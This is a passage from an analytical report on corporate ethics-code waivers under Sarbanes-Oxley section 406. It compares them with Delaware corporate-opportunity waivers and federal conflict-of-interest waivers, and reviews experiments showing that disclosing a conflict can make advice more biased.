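Removed web notices and disputed approvals would reduce the 33, while small deals, gifts and share trades would add to it. It is impossible to say how far these errors cancel out. The 33 is probably somewhat too high for large deals with top officers, and the study offers no estimate for anything else.

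### Filings since 2008

*A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures* (Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues, 2024) is the largest later study. It covers every Form 8-K that companies filed under Item 5.05 from 2004 to 2020, 2,121 in all, or about 125 a year. Earlier studies each used fewer than 50 filings.

Most of the 2,121 filings are not waivers. Companies report both amendments and waivers under Item 5.05 of Form 8-K, so a search for that item in the SEC's database returns both. Cullinan and colleagues sorted the filings with a statistical technique that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. It produced four topics: waivers, updates and clarifications, substantive changes, and filings in which a company merged its codes or split off a separate one for its senior financial officers. Companies filed fewer reports in the later years, and updates and clarifications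 became the main type.

In the 2007 survey, four of the 102 items that Rodrigues counted were waivers, or about 4%. If the same share of the 2,121 were waivers, companies filed about 83 in 17 years, or roughly five a year. Because this estimate rests on only four waivers, the true total could be anywhere from about 20 to about 200. The growing share of routine updates suggests that waivers made up a smaller share in later years. Still, the estimate is close to the six or seven a year that Rodrigues and Stegemoller's count implies.

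Cullinan and colleagues also tested the market's reaction, and they too found no significant effect on prices. Their sample was almost 60 times as large, so they were less likely to miss a small effect on the average price. But most of their filings were amendments, many of them trivial, which could hide a real reaction to the waivers.

Cullinan and colleagues did find that trading volume and volatility changed significantly around the filings. This can happen without any change in the average price if some investors see the news as bad and others don't. They read it as a sign that the disclosures cause differences of opinion, which would agree with the Senate committee's view in 2002 that investors have an interest in codes of ethics. But investors may have been reacting to something else in the same report. One Form 8-K from 2021 announced a change to the company's code or a waiver together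 with changes to its bylaws and shareholders' rights, and those might well interest investors more.

The filings after 2008 can't show how many waivers went undisclosed, because a company that doesn't disclose a waiver files nothing about it. The evidence on that is still the cross-check of 200 companies, whose data are almost two decades old. Anyone with access to companies' codes and proxy statements could repeat the cross-check for the years since.

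## Why are so few waivers disclosed?

Companies disclose few waivers largely because their codes rarely forbid outright what officers want to do. A typical code lets disinterested directors approve a conflict of interest, and many lawyers think this approval is not a waiver. This doesn't explain why some companies apparently broke a clear rule in their own code and published no notice. Most were probably careless, since they listed the same deals in their proxy statements, and the SEC gave them little reason to be careful in the disclosure rule's first years. Legal scholars disagree about whether to blame Congress, the SEC or the companies, and therefore about the remedy.

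### Is an approval a waiver?

Lawyers were arguing about the word before the SEC had finished the rule. In October 2002 the SEC proposed that companies disclose waivers, and it asked for comments on whether the term would cause difficulties of interpretation. In a letter of December 19, the American Bar Association's Committee on Federal Regulation of Securities (2002) replied that it would. The committee, a group of securities lawyers, listed decisions that the SEC should not treat as waivers:

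- a decision not to discipline someone for breaking the code
- a decision only to reprimand him
- a decision, after investigating the facts or interpreting the code, that he had not broken it

Langevoort interprets the letter to mean that an approval is not a waiver. If a code permits any deal that the directors have approved, a lawyer can describe their vote as a finding that nobody broke the code. The committee never said this so directly, but it came closer when it discussed privacy. Many codes prohibit "lavish" gifts and let a supervisor decide which gifts are lavish, and the committee could not tell whether the SEC would count every gift a supervisor approved as a waiver. It had the same doubt about codes that forbid business with family members, because in a remote place an officer's relative may be the only supplier.

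The SEC had predicted that waivers would be "relatively rare events". The committee doubted this because the number would depend on how companies drafted their codes. It expected "a flood of filings" about routine decisions from companies that wanted to be safe. Companies filed only 36 waivers in six years, but the committee was right that the number depends on drafting.

The committee asked the SEC to exclude the listed decisions, drop the idea of an implicit waiver and stop requiring the officer's name. In the final rule, the SEC met one of these complaints by limiting the duty to material departures, but it still covered implicit waivers and required the name. The SEC did not say whether an approval counts as a waiver. Paul Atkins, then a commissioner, received a copy of the letter. He now chairs the SEC and could settle the question in his review of its disclosure rules.

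Langevoort calls this silence strategic. He thinks the ambiguity was so obvious that the SEC's staff could hardly have missed it, and that by saying nothing the SEC let the bar's reading stand without having to admit how little of the rule that reading left. He is inferring a motive from the result, and his account of what happened next is easier to accept. Securities lawyers learn from one another, especially from the leading practitioners who run committees like the bar association's, so he suspects the narrow reading quickly became the normal one.

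Mori found signs that companies read "waiver" narrowly in practice. According to Langevoort, she cites a well-known corporate lawyer who urged clients to narrow what might count as a waiver, and a company whose code states that an approval is not one. Mori calls this reading "hypertechnical" and objects that it keeps investors from learning of an officer's conflict in time.

### The finance chief's sister again

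A few words in a code can determine whether a purchase needs a waiver. Suppose the code of the Nasdaq company whose finance chief has a sister with a trucking firm says, "No officer may cause the company to buy from a relative's business." The finance chief would need a waiver to buy from the sister's firm. If the code added "unless the audit committee approves the purchase in advance," the committee could approve the same purchase without a waiver.

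The finance chief reports the conflict and stays out of the negotiations. On a Monday the audit committee accepts the bid from her sister's firm, worth $2 million a year, because it is the lowest. The shorter code would have required the company to publish a notice about the same contract by Friday. But she has done what the longer code asks, so on the lawyers' reading the company publishes nothing.

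Shareholders might hear of the contract before the next proxy statement if the company reports it on Form 8-K as a material contract, but a large company could reasonably decide that $2 million of deliveries is not material. The company had to report the nine words once if it added them after its code was in force, but never if they were there from the beginning.

The clause does not help a finance chief who hides the contract, because she has no approval. If the general counsel notices the invoice and does nothing, the company has granted an implicit waiver. With such a clause, the rule therefore applies mostly to companies that have tolerated a concealed deal, and those companies are the least likely to publish a notice.

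### Which reading is right?

The lawyers have the stronger argument about wording. A waiver requires a departure from a provision of the code, and following a provision is hard to describe as departing from it. Langevoort adds that state law has long handled conflicts this way. Under section 144 of Delaware's corporate statute, as Rodrigues described it in 2009, a deal is not voidable solely because an officer has an interest in it if the disinterested directors approved it knowing the material facts. A code with an approval clause copies that arrangement, so in Langevoort's view directors who find a deal fair have not excused anything.

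The purpose of the law favors Mori. Enron's board had acted under such a clause, and the company's own people called the result a waiver. Rodrigues and Stegemoller also rely on a Senate subcommittee's report that criticized the directors for waiving the code. Langevoort gives the report little weight as a guide to the statute, because Congress does not vote on investigative reports and their writers may not be the people who draft the law. He nonetheless suspects that Rodrigues and Stegemoller are right about the drafters' intent, and thinks "approval" would have been a far better word than "waiver".

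The two sides disagree less about what Congress meant than about whether companies must act on a meaning that neither Congress nor the SEC wrote down. Langevoort says that most lawyers, including very reasonable ones, feel no moral duty to fill gaps that an agency has chosen to leave, especially when they doubt the law itself. Many securities lawyers regarded much of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as bad political theater.

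Mori proposes changing the SEC's instructions so that companies must promptly disclose every approval that lets a senior officer take part in a transaction or activity that creates a conflict. The company would then have to report the sister's contract under either version of its code. Her proposal would revive some of the bar committee's worries about trivial filings, since a code may require approval for a supplier's dinner as well as a supplier's contract, but a minimum size would address most of them. A harder problem is that a company can also stop requiring approvals. If the code merely tells officers to handle conflicts responsibly, nobody has to vote on the sister's bid, and the company has no approval to disclose.

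### Did the rule make codes looser?

Manne expected companies to respond in that way. He used section 406 as an example in a January blog post, Truth on the Market's *On Disclosure the Hydraulic Theory* (2006), and developed the general argument the next year in a law review article, *The Hydraulic Theory of Disclosure Regulation and Other Costs of Disclosure* (Manne, 2007). Manne argues that people who defend disclosure rules treat the regulated behavior as fixed. They ask whether publicity will reduce bad conduct and forget that people may switch to other conduct, which may be worse. If a company has to publish its chief executive's pay, he may take less money and more perks. People switch more when the substitutes are better, just as a rise in the price of butter matters more when margarine is available.

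Loosening a code is a good substitute for granting waivers. Each waiver requires a public notice and may prompt awkward questions, while an amendment requires only one routine notice. Suppose a board expects to excuse a top officer every second year and estimates that each waiver notice costs the company $50,000. Over ten years, the five notices would cost $250,000. If redrafting the clause costs $20,000, the board will redraft it unless it values the strict rule at more than $230,000.

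A strict rule may be worth that much because it restrains officers, but investors give a company little credit for it if they cannot tell a strict code from a loose one. A 2003 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, which Rodrigues cites, predicted that investors would not be able to tell one vague boilerplate code from another. It also predicted that general counsel might advise boards to draft very narrow codes, for fear that the market would misjudge a sensible waiver and a court would second-guess it.

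At least some lawyers gave advice along these lines. A 2004 handbook from the Practising Law Institute, which trains lawyers, told companies that "the less frequently" they needed to grant waivers, "the better". It also cautioned that a company should not draft its code solely to minimize waivers, since the code might then fall short of what the SEC and the exchanges require. Nasdaq's requirements are fairly demanding on paper. According to Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog, a listed company's code must contain clear and objective compliance standards and a mechanism for enforcing them promptly and consistently. Yet Rodrigues and Stegemoller, in a draft that Manne quotes on Truth on the Market, complain of "weasel wording" that makes it hard to find an actual violation.

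To confirm Manne's prediction, a researcher would need the same companies' codes from, say, 2001 and 2005. She would sort the conflict clauses into flat bans, bans with an approval clause and general appeals to good conduct, then count how many companies moved toward the weaker kinds. The Act might not be the cause of any shift, because the exchanges were writing their own code requirements in the same years. She could allow for that by comparing the rules for top officers with those for ordinary employees, whose waivers a company need not disclose. If flat bans fell from 50% to 30% of companies for officers and from 50% to 45% for employees, the duty to disclose might explain about 15 points of the officers' 20-point fall. The comparison would be less clear for companies with a single code for everyone.

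Neither Manne nor Rodrigues and Stegemoller made such a comparison. According to Rodrigues, the legal scholar Joshua Newberg concluded that codes had changed only modestly in response to section 406, which counts somewhat against Manne. *Principles and Influence in Codes of Ethics* (Canary and Jennings, 2008) did compare codes from before and after the Act, 46 in all. It mapped how the words in each text connect with one another and found more emphasis on compliance after the Act. But that finding concerns the codes' general language. The nine words about the audit committee would hardly alter such a map, although they remove the duty to disclose the sister's contract.

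Enron gives a reason to doubt Manne's claim that the rule made codes worse. Its code had an approval clause before companies had any duty to disclose waivers, and state law gave other companies a reason to write similar clauses. If most codes already had them, the rule did little harm and repealing it would do little good. If Manne is right, the harm extends beyond the officers the rule covers. Rodrigues points out that one code usually governs many executives, so a clause that a company softens for its finance chief is softer for all of them.

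Manne proposes no fix. He doubts that more prescriptive regulation would do better, because the complexity that makes companies' responses to disclosure hard to predict would also affect their responses to stricter rules. He also notes that leaving investors less informed can cost less than the best available rule. His theory could explain the 70 cases in which a loose code permitted the deal, but it is much less helpful in explaining the 33 in which a company seems to have kept a stricter code and ignored the duty to disclose.

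### Mistake, manipulation or indifference

Rodrigues and Stegemoller offer three possible causes for those 33 cases: mistake, manipulation and indifference. Their 2009 draft mentioned only the first two. They do not say how often each was the cause, but the way they found the cases gives some indication.

Deliberate concealment is a poor explanation, because each company reported the deal in its own proxy statement. A company might still gain by skipping the earlier notice, since shareholders would learn of the deal months later, among many pages about the annual meeting, and might never check it against the code. But a company with a careful lawyer could have avoided the notice legally by adding an approval clause to the code, so the companies that broke the rule were probably not the ones that had thought hardest about avoiding it.

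Mistakes are easy to make under this rule. A lawyer preparing the proxy statement in March may learn of a lease that the chief executive signed the previous summer. The form requires her to list the lease. To notice that the company also missed a deadline for filing a notice the year before, she has to read the code, decide that the lease was a material departure from it and work out who knew. Even if she does notice, filing late would draw attention to the company's failure, while keeping quiet has no consequences unless somebody complains. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company missed the deadline by mistake or kept quiet out of indifference.

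Rodrigues and Stegemoller would replace the duty to disclose waivers with a duty to immediately disclose related-party transactions involving the chief executive, finance chief or chief accounting officer, whatever the company's code says. This would end the argument over what counts as a waiver and remove the incentive to loosen codes. A lawyer reviewing a lease would need to ask only whether the chief executive was on both sides of it.

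The proposals give different results for the finance chief. The table is based on the lawyers' view that a waiver notice is due only when the board departs from the code, and on the assumption that Mori's proposal would add approvals to the existing duty.

| What happens | Present rule | Mori | Rodrigues and Stegemoller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code bans deals with relatives, and the board makes an exception for the sister | Prompt notice | Prompt notice | Prompt notice |
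| The code allows such deals with the audit committee's approval, which it gives | No notice | Prompt notice | Prompt notice |
| The code requires no approval, and the company signs | No notice | No notice | Prompt notice |
| The finance chief hides the contract, and the general counsel finds it and does nothing | Notice after a reasonable time | Notice after a reasonable time | Notice due immediately, though the general counsel may ignore that too |
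| The board lets the finance chief sell shares in a period when the code bars insiders from trading | Prompt notice | Prompt notice | No notice |

Rodrigues and Stegemoller's rule would not cover waivers of blackout periods, which made up three of the four waivers in the 2007 survey. Those waivers were trivial, so the loss seems small. Shareholders would also no longer learn that a board had made an exception to its own rules, the distinctive information in a waiver notice, but they almost never learn this now.

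Some evidence suggests that companies would comply better with a duty tied to the deal. The companies in the sample reported at least a hundred deals with insiders in their proxy statements in the years when they disclosed only one waiver. Nobody knows how many deals they left out, but companies seem to find it easier to report a transaction than a breach. Manne opposes this remedy too, possibly because, on his theory, a chief executive who must announce a lease within days might instead ask for a larger salary or a company apartment.

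### What did the SEC do about it?

Langevoort is less inclined than Rodrigues and Stegemoller to blame the SEC and the lawyers. He counts section 406 among the parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that are "mainly rhetorical". He argues that Congress wanted to respond to a notorious story but did not even require companies to disclose conflicts like Fastow's as they arose. Congress also put the section under financial disclosure rather than corporate responsibility, so it may have cared only about honest accounts. The bar association's committee had argued for that narrow purpose in 2002.

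The SEC was also working to a tight deadline on bigger tasks, including a far more contentious rule about internal controls and new duties for lawyers and audit committees. Langevoort suspects that the commissioners were tired of adding burdens. These pressures explain a hurried definition better than they explain the SEC's conduct as a whole, because the SEC also went beyond the statute. It extended the rule to chief executives and invented the implicit waiver, which the bar committee wanted removed.

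The SEC's apparent failure to enforce the rule is harder to excuse. As of April 2010, Langevoort knew of no high-profile case in which the SEC had challenged the narrow reading of "waiver", and had not heard of senior officials objecting to it in their many talks to securities lawyers each year. Companies had apparently not got into serious trouble over it in the SEC's regular reviews of their filings, though he allows that the staff may have criticized some privately. Rodrigues and Stegemoller call the duty "currently unenforced". These accounts cover only the rule's first seven years, so they don't show whether the SEC brought cases later.

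Private lawsuits give companies little reason to disclose waivers. Newberg argued that Enron's investors could have sued over Fastow's partnerships even without section 406, because hiding them was probably a material omission under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud. In a scandal of that size, a missing waiver notice adds little to the company's legal risk, and nobody is likely to sue over a small lease. Rodrigues notes that suits of this kind catch only the most egregious cases. A board in those years could therefore expect definite harm from publishing a notice and almost none from staying silent.

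More enforcement would probably have produced more notices, but only from some companies. The SEC could have pursued the 33 apparent violations, but it would have had difficulty pursuing a company whose code permitted the deal unless it first declared that approvals are waivers or that codes must ban conflicts. A few early cases against companies that broke outright bans might also have encouraged other companies to adopt an approval clause, as Manne would predict.

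Langevoort doubts that a broader rule would have exposed the worst conflicts. A notice of a waiver or an approval implies that independent directors considered the deal fair, so it may reassure shareholders when they should worry. If the company knows of facts that suggest the deal was unfair but omits them, the notice is misleading and investors can sue. But a board that has been deceived will publish the notice in good faith. His objection is strongest when the notice is as brief as the SEC's rule allows. Readers who knew the size of the deal as well as the officer's name could judge the board's opinion for themselves.

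Langevoort supports a smaller fix that Rodrigues and Stegemoller also recommend. Companies that report a contract with an insider on Form 8-K as a material contract would have to flag it as a conflict of interest. Langevoort would add guidance on when such a contract is large enough to count as material. This needs no new statute and does not depend on any company's code. But without the guidance, the sister's contract might still go unreported.

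The exchanges have changed their own rules without changing the definition of a waiver. *Codes of Conduct* (2023), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, reported that when Nasdaq let board committees approve waivers in 2023, it also required foreign private issuers to disclose waivers for directors and executive officers within four business days. This ended the long delay that the SEC's rule allows those companies. The change does not affect a company whose code contains an approval clause.

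### Do boards simply refuse?

Companies may also disclose few waivers because boards grant few. The SEC expected this in 2002, and Compliance Week described waivers as rare. Belmont University's *Belmont Business Ethics Professors Validate Effectiveness of Sarbanes-Oxley 406* describes an 11-year study, co-authored by its professors O.C. and Linda Ferrell, that supports having a code for senior financial officers. If codes improve conduct, fewer officers will ask for waivers. But a university's announcement about its own professors is weak evidence, and a code can do good whether or not anyone discloses waivers of it.

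About half the companies that Rodrigues and Stegemoller studied may have had nothing to disclose, at least among deals large enough for a proxy statement. Across 200 companies, they found 33 apparent violations and 70 deals that a loose code allowed. Even if each of these 103 cases involved a different company, the other 97 companies would show no sign of an unreported conflict.

The claim that companies disclose every waiver they grant is only technically true of those with loose codes. Their boards granted no waivers, but their officers still did business with the companies. The claim is false for most of the 33, unless those companies posted notices that later disappeared from their websites or their boards approved the deals under the code.

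The explanation is most plausible for share trading. An officer who wants to sell during a blackout can usually wait a few weeks, so a board can refuse without doing much harm to anyone. Refusing a bid from an officer's sister may mean losing the company's cheapest supplier, and canceling a lease with the chief executive may mean moving a warehouse. Boards have more reason to approve these deals, which are also the ones that approval clauses cover. Some boards may have refused requests to avoid publishing a notice, but companies do not have to report refusals, so the filings cannot show how many did.

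## How common are disclosed waivers under other rules?

Two other US rules produce far more waivers than the rule on ethics codes. Companies filed about six ethics-code waivers a year. Between 1995 and early 2016, an estimated 1,600 companies disclosed that they had given up claims to business their insiders might take for themselves, and federal agencies reported 249 waivers of the main criminal conflict-of-interest law in 2025 alone. But the larger counts include some permissions that securities lawyers would call amendments or approvals, and the federal figure looks much smaller relative to the number of people covered.

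### What Delaware changed in 2000

The duty of loyalty forbids an officer, director or controlling shareholder from taking a business opportunity that belongs to the company without first offering it to the company. To decide whether an opportunity belongs to the company, Delaware courts consider whether the company could afford it, whether it is in the company's line of business, whether the company had an interest or expectancy in it, and whether taking it would conflict with the insider's duties.

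Directors could always turn down a particular opportunity and leave the insider free to pursue it, but they could not safely give up opportunities in advance. *Contracting Out of the Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty* (Rauterberg and Talley, 2017) traces this limit to a 1989 case about Tri-Star Pictures. In a deal for Coca-Cola's entertainment business, Tri-Star had amended its charter, the company's founding document, to protect its directors from liability for taking certain opportunities. A shareholder sued, and the court refused to dismiss the case because the clause could excuse disloyalty, which Delaware law did not let a charter do.

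This became a practical problem as venture capital grew in the 1990s. Venture capitalists sit on the boards of several companies and owe undivided loyalty to each, so a director who hears of a promising acquisition may have to offer it to two companies that compete for it. Prosper Marketplace, an early online lender, had four outside directors who served on the boards of at least 14 other companies. It is hard to see how these directors could have met their duties to every company.

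Since 2000, section 122(17) of Delaware's corporate statute has let a company renounce its interest in "specified business opportunities or specified classes or categories of business opportunities," either in its charter or by a vote of the board. The waiver can cover officers, directors and shareholders. Courts can still review the decision to adopt a waiver, including when directors approve one that benefits themselves. Eight other states had passed similar laws by 2017.

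An opportunity waiver therefore works more like an amendment than like the waivers that the SEC's rule covers. The company changes the rule in advance, so a director who later takes an opportunity has not departed from it.

### How many companies have an opportunity waiver?

Few people expected companies to use the new power much, and it was hard to check whether they did. Talley recalls in Columbia Law School's *The Ties Between Loyalty and Shareholder Value* that "you had no idea where to look," because a company could put the waiver in its charter, its bylaws, a board resolution or a contract.

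Rauterberg and Talley searched more than 21 million SEC filings from 1995 to March 2016 for sentences that combined words such as "waive" or "renounce" with "business opportunity" and similar phrases. The search found 10,682 candidates. With research assistants, they read a random 1,000 of these and found 628 waiver disclosures from 427 companies. They used this hand-checked sample to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort documents from examples. The classifier agreed with the sample about 93% of the time and identified 6,859 disclosures from 1,592 companies in the full set.

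The number of companies is a better measure than the number of disclosures, since many disclosures repeat a waiver the same company had already mentioned. The number of companies is still more than 40 times the 36 ethics-code waivers that companies filed in the six years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The periods differ by far too little to explain the gap.

Most of the waivers were broad. In about 36% of the disclosures in the hand-checked sample, the company gave up all corporate opportunities, and in another 48% it gave up all but a reserved category. Only 17% followed the wording of the Delaware statute and listed the opportunities being renounced. Directors benefited from 72% of the waivers and officers from 49%. The figure for officers is surprising, because officers normally work full time for one company and have less need to divide their loyalty.

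Some waivers name a single person. In 2007, the software company NetSuite excused Lawrence Ellison, its majority shareholder and a board member, from presenting business opportunities to it, and disclosed this in its share offering prospectus. So companies are willing to tell investors that they have released a named insider from a duty of loyalty, at least when the insider is important enough to them.

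### How investors reacted

Rauterberg and Talley could measure the market's reaction for only 81 companies. Their shares rose an average of 0.5% to 1.75% more than expected around the first disclosure, depending on the pricing model and the number of days counted. Most of the results were weak. The rise was statistically significant under every model only in the window from the day before the disclosure to two days after it, and that was on a one-sided test.

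The 81 also leave out much of the group the law was meant to help. Rauterberg and Talley needed at least 35 days of trading before the disclosure to estimate a share's normal behavior, and many companies adopt a waiver when they first sell shares to the public.

Companies also tended to announce the waivers alongside other news, such as a large investment or the spin-off of a subsidiary. Rauterberg and Talley reply that investors may refuse to make these deals without a waiver, so it makes sense to value the two together. That is a fair way to judge the package, but it does not show that shareholders gained from the waiver itself, since a narrower one might have secured the same investment.

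Later research is less favorable. State legislators wanted to help small companies raise money but wrote laws that apply to companies of any size, according to *Disloyal Managers and Shareholders’ Wealth* (2023), a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance summary of a study of these laws. *Corporate duty waivers limit organic company growth and innovation* (2022), a news release about the same research, reports that investment in research and development fell by nearly one fifth. The data covered 9,692 US companies from 1996 to 2017. Small companies did benefit, which agrees with the event study, where companies with less than $1 billion in assets gained 2.3% and larger ones 0.7%. The two studies do not necessarily conflict on larger companies, because a share price can rise on news of an investment even if the company later loses some of its best projects because of the waiver that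 came with it.

### Who can excuse a federal official?

Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars executive branch employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, though their agencies can waive the ban in individual cases. Presidents have also required their appointees to sign ethics pledges with further restrictions, and federal regulations cover apparent conflicts of interest.

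| Permission | What it allows | Who grants it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 208(b)(1) waiver | Working on a matter that affects the employee's own finances | The employee's agency |
| Section 208(b)(3) waiver | The same, for a temporary outside expert on an advisory committee | The expert's agency |
| Pledge waiver | Something the president's pledge forbids, such as working on a former employer's business within two years | Under Obama's order, the White House budget director, after consulting the president's lawyer; under Trump's 2017 order, the president or someone he chose |
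| Impartiality authorization | Working on a matter although a reasonable person might doubt the employee's impartiality | The employee's agency |

Unlike companies that waive their ethics codes, agencies do not have to announce section 208 waivers within days. The public usually has to request them. In correspondence published as MuckRock's *18 U.S.C. 208*, the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees ethics programs across the executive branch, told one requester to ask the employee's own agency. OGE did post pledge waivers from the Obama administration on its website.

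On April 28, 2017, OGE asked every agency, including the White House, for all waivers and authorizations given to appointees in the previous 12 months. The White House budget office questioned OGE's authority and asked it to suspend the request, but OGE's director, Walter Shaub, refused. The White House published its own list on May 31, a day before the deadline, and OGE released the agencies' data a week later.

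According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Government Ethics*, the results showed 60 waivers and authorizations in the year, and 126 agencies said they had granted none. The table compares that year's counts for the two main kinds of waiver with later counts.

| Period | Who the count covers | Section 208(b)(1) waivers | Pledge waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, May 2016 to January 20, 2017 | White House appointees | 1 | 0 |
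| Trump, January 20 to April 30, 2017 | White House appointees | 4 | 8 |
| Both, May 2016 to April 2017 | All executive branch appointees | 8 | 18 |
| 2021 to 2024, yearly average | All employees | 120 | Not included |
| 2025 | All employees | 249 | Not included |

The figures for 2016 and 2017 cover only appointees, so the jump to 120 a year does not mean that waivers became 15 times as common. The pledge figures do not show how many people the White House excused, because in 2017 it also reported waivers for whole groups, including everyone in the White House Office and all former employees of the law firm Jones Day who had joined the executive branch.

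The 2025 total comes from the Office of Government Ethics' *Results from the Annual Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire*, which compiles agencies' own reports without verifying them. Agencies also granted 102 waivers to outside experts on advisory committees. The average for 2021 to 2024 comes from *The Erosion of Agency Ethics Programs* (Dylus-Yukins and Payne, 2026), an analysis by the Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group. It concludes that ethics officials now excuse conflicts more readily. That may be right, but 2025 was also the first year of an administration, when many new officials arrive with investments and ties to former employers. A fairer comparison would be with 2021 alone, also a first year.

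Pledge waivers are harder to count because OGE dropped the section on the pledge from its 2025 survey. Access to other waivers remains uneven. In July 2025, the Campaign Legal Center (2025) complained that agencies had not released ethics records, including any conflict-of-interest waivers for 69 officials at the Federal Trade Commission. The complaint doesn't establish how many of the 69 had waivers.

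Even a released waiver may not reveal much. Raw Story's *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (2026) describes a waiver that let an SEC investigator hold stock in companies under investigation. The government had blacked out the investigator's name, whereas the SEC requires a company that waives its ethics code for its finance chief to publish that person's name. Raw Story is a partisan news site, and the article relies on another outlet's reporting.

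### Are ethics-code waivers unusually rare?

Counted per person, ethics-code waivers are not much rarer than federal ones. In 2025, federal employees and outside experts whose jobs could create conflicts filed about 440,000 required financial disclosure reports. There was one section 208(b)(1) waiver for about every 1,800 reports, or one for every 3,700 at the average rate of the previous four years. Rodrigues and Stegemoller found one disclosed waiver in roughly 1,000 company-years, or one for every 3,000 to 4,000 officers a year if each company has three or four covered officers. The company rate is based on a single waiver, so the similarity could be a coincidence, but it suggests that comparing total waivers exaggerates the difference.

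The larger difference is in how often conflicts went ahead without a waiver. Agencies referred 141 possible violations of the conflict-of-interest and financial disclosure laws to the Justice Department in 2025. Even if every one had been a real breach of section 208, waivers would have outnumbered them. Among the 200 companies, there was one disclosed waiver for every 33 apparent violations. Agencies may miss many breaches, though, and nobody has checked agency employees the way Rodrigues and Stegemoller checked proxy statements.

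### Does protection from liability explain the difference?

One explanation is that the recipients want these other waivers. An official who works on a matter affecting his own shares could go to prison if he has no written waiver. A venture capitalist who joins a board without an opportunity waiver risks a lawsuit over his next investment, and he can ask for the waiver before he commits any money. An ethics code is only a company's own rule, and state law already gives considerable protection to deals that disinterested directors have approved. Calling the approval a waiver would add little except a public notice.

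The data on opportunity waivers mostly support this. The waivers were rare before Delaware made them enforceable. Companies incorporated in Delaware account for 88% of the disclosures that the classifier found and could match to financial data, but only 51% of the companies in that database. California and New York, which had no such statute, together account for about 1% of the disclosures but over 5% of the companies.

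Legal protection is only part of the explanation. Disclosures stayed low for about three years after the Delaware law passed and began to rise sharply only in 2004. Nevada and Texas also passed waiver statutes, but their companies are underrepresented too, and Texas companies are hardly more likely than Californian ones to have a waiver. Rauterberg and Talley suggest that Delaware's early start and the familiarity of its courts and lawyers also mattered.

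The federal data fit less well with the idea that fear of prosecution drives the demand for waivers. Only eight of the 60 permissions in the 2017 data concerned the criminal law, and 33 were impartiality authorizations, which cover conduct that by definition does not violate section 208. Prosecution is also unlikely. Of the 141 referrals in 2025, the Justice Department had accepted eight and declined 121 when agencies reported.

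A better explanation for the federal numbers is that ethics officials look for conflicts in advance. They have 60 days to review each disclosure report, and when they find a problem, the employee must sell the asset, stay out of the matter or get written permission. The official who signs the permission may want a record as much as the employee does.

The federal count also includes approvals granted under the rules, such as impartiality authorizations, while companies leave comparable approvals out of theirs. If companies counted as OGE did in 2017, they would include an audit committee's vote to accept a bid from the finance chief's sister.

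The few ethics-code waivers whose contents are known give the liability explanation some further support. Three of the four from early 2007 concerned blackout periods. Insider trading is a crime, so an officer who wants to trade during a blackout has reason to want the board's permission on record, especially if the board has also determined, as it did at Open Solutions, that he has no inside information.

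## Does having to disclose change how people behave?

Having to disclose can change how people behave, sometimes for the worse. In one laboratory experiment, advisers who had to reveal a conflict of interest exaggerated more than advisers who could keep it quiet. In another, advice was most honest when the adviser's conflict was public and the client could fine him. A code of ethics improved students' conduct only when they had to declare openly whether they would follow it. Large companies with a special code for their financial officers have done better than others on several measures, but researchers haven't shown that the code was the reason.

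### Two opposite predictions

Supporters of disclosure expect publicity to make officers slower to ask for waivers and boards slower to grant them. Lawmakers rely widely on this idea. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies involve disclosure.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) draw on psychology to argue that disclosure can instead make an adviser more biased. An adviser who expects her client to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel that misleading him is fair once she has warned him, which they call moral licensing.

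Neither effect would matter if clients discounted the advice enough. Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, doubts that they can. A client has to guess how much the conflict has biased the advice and then correct for it, and people find it hard to ignore a number they have heard. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, and gave each a suggested answer 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up, or down. The students' answers followed the suggestions, and the warnings had no significant effect.

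Something similar could happen to the reader of a waiver notice. PriceSmart said it paid no more than the market price for flights on its insiders' plane. A shareholder may know that the company had a motive to say this and still use the claim as a starting point when judging the deal.

Under the waiver rule, the officer discloses the conflict to the board, and the company then discloses the waiver to the market. Moral licensing applies most directly to the officer. If he has told the directors everything, he may feel free to bargain hard against the company because they know about his conflict of interest. Nobody knows whether disclosure to Enron's board had this effect on Fastow.

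### Advisers and jars of coins

Cain and colleagues tested their predictions on 147 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates. Some students were estimators, who guessed the value of six jars of coins that held between $10 and $27 each. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others were advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error.

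The researchers divided the advisers into three groups. Advisers in one group earned more when their estimators were accurate. Those in the other two earned more the further their estimators guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. In one of these two groups, the estimators didn't know about this conflict of interest, while in the other they read about it in bold type directly under the adviser's suggestion.

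| Average per round | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between guess and suggestion | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
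| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration in the advice. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4. They made larger errors than estimators who didn't know about it and earned about a fifth less, although the difference in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance. Learning the true values after each of the last three rounds didn't help them, but three rounds is a short time to learn.

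The evidence about the advisers is stronger than the evidence about the estimators. Students generally undervalued the jars, which were worth $18.16 on average, so exaggerated advice was sometimes close to the true value by accident. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were too high or too low.

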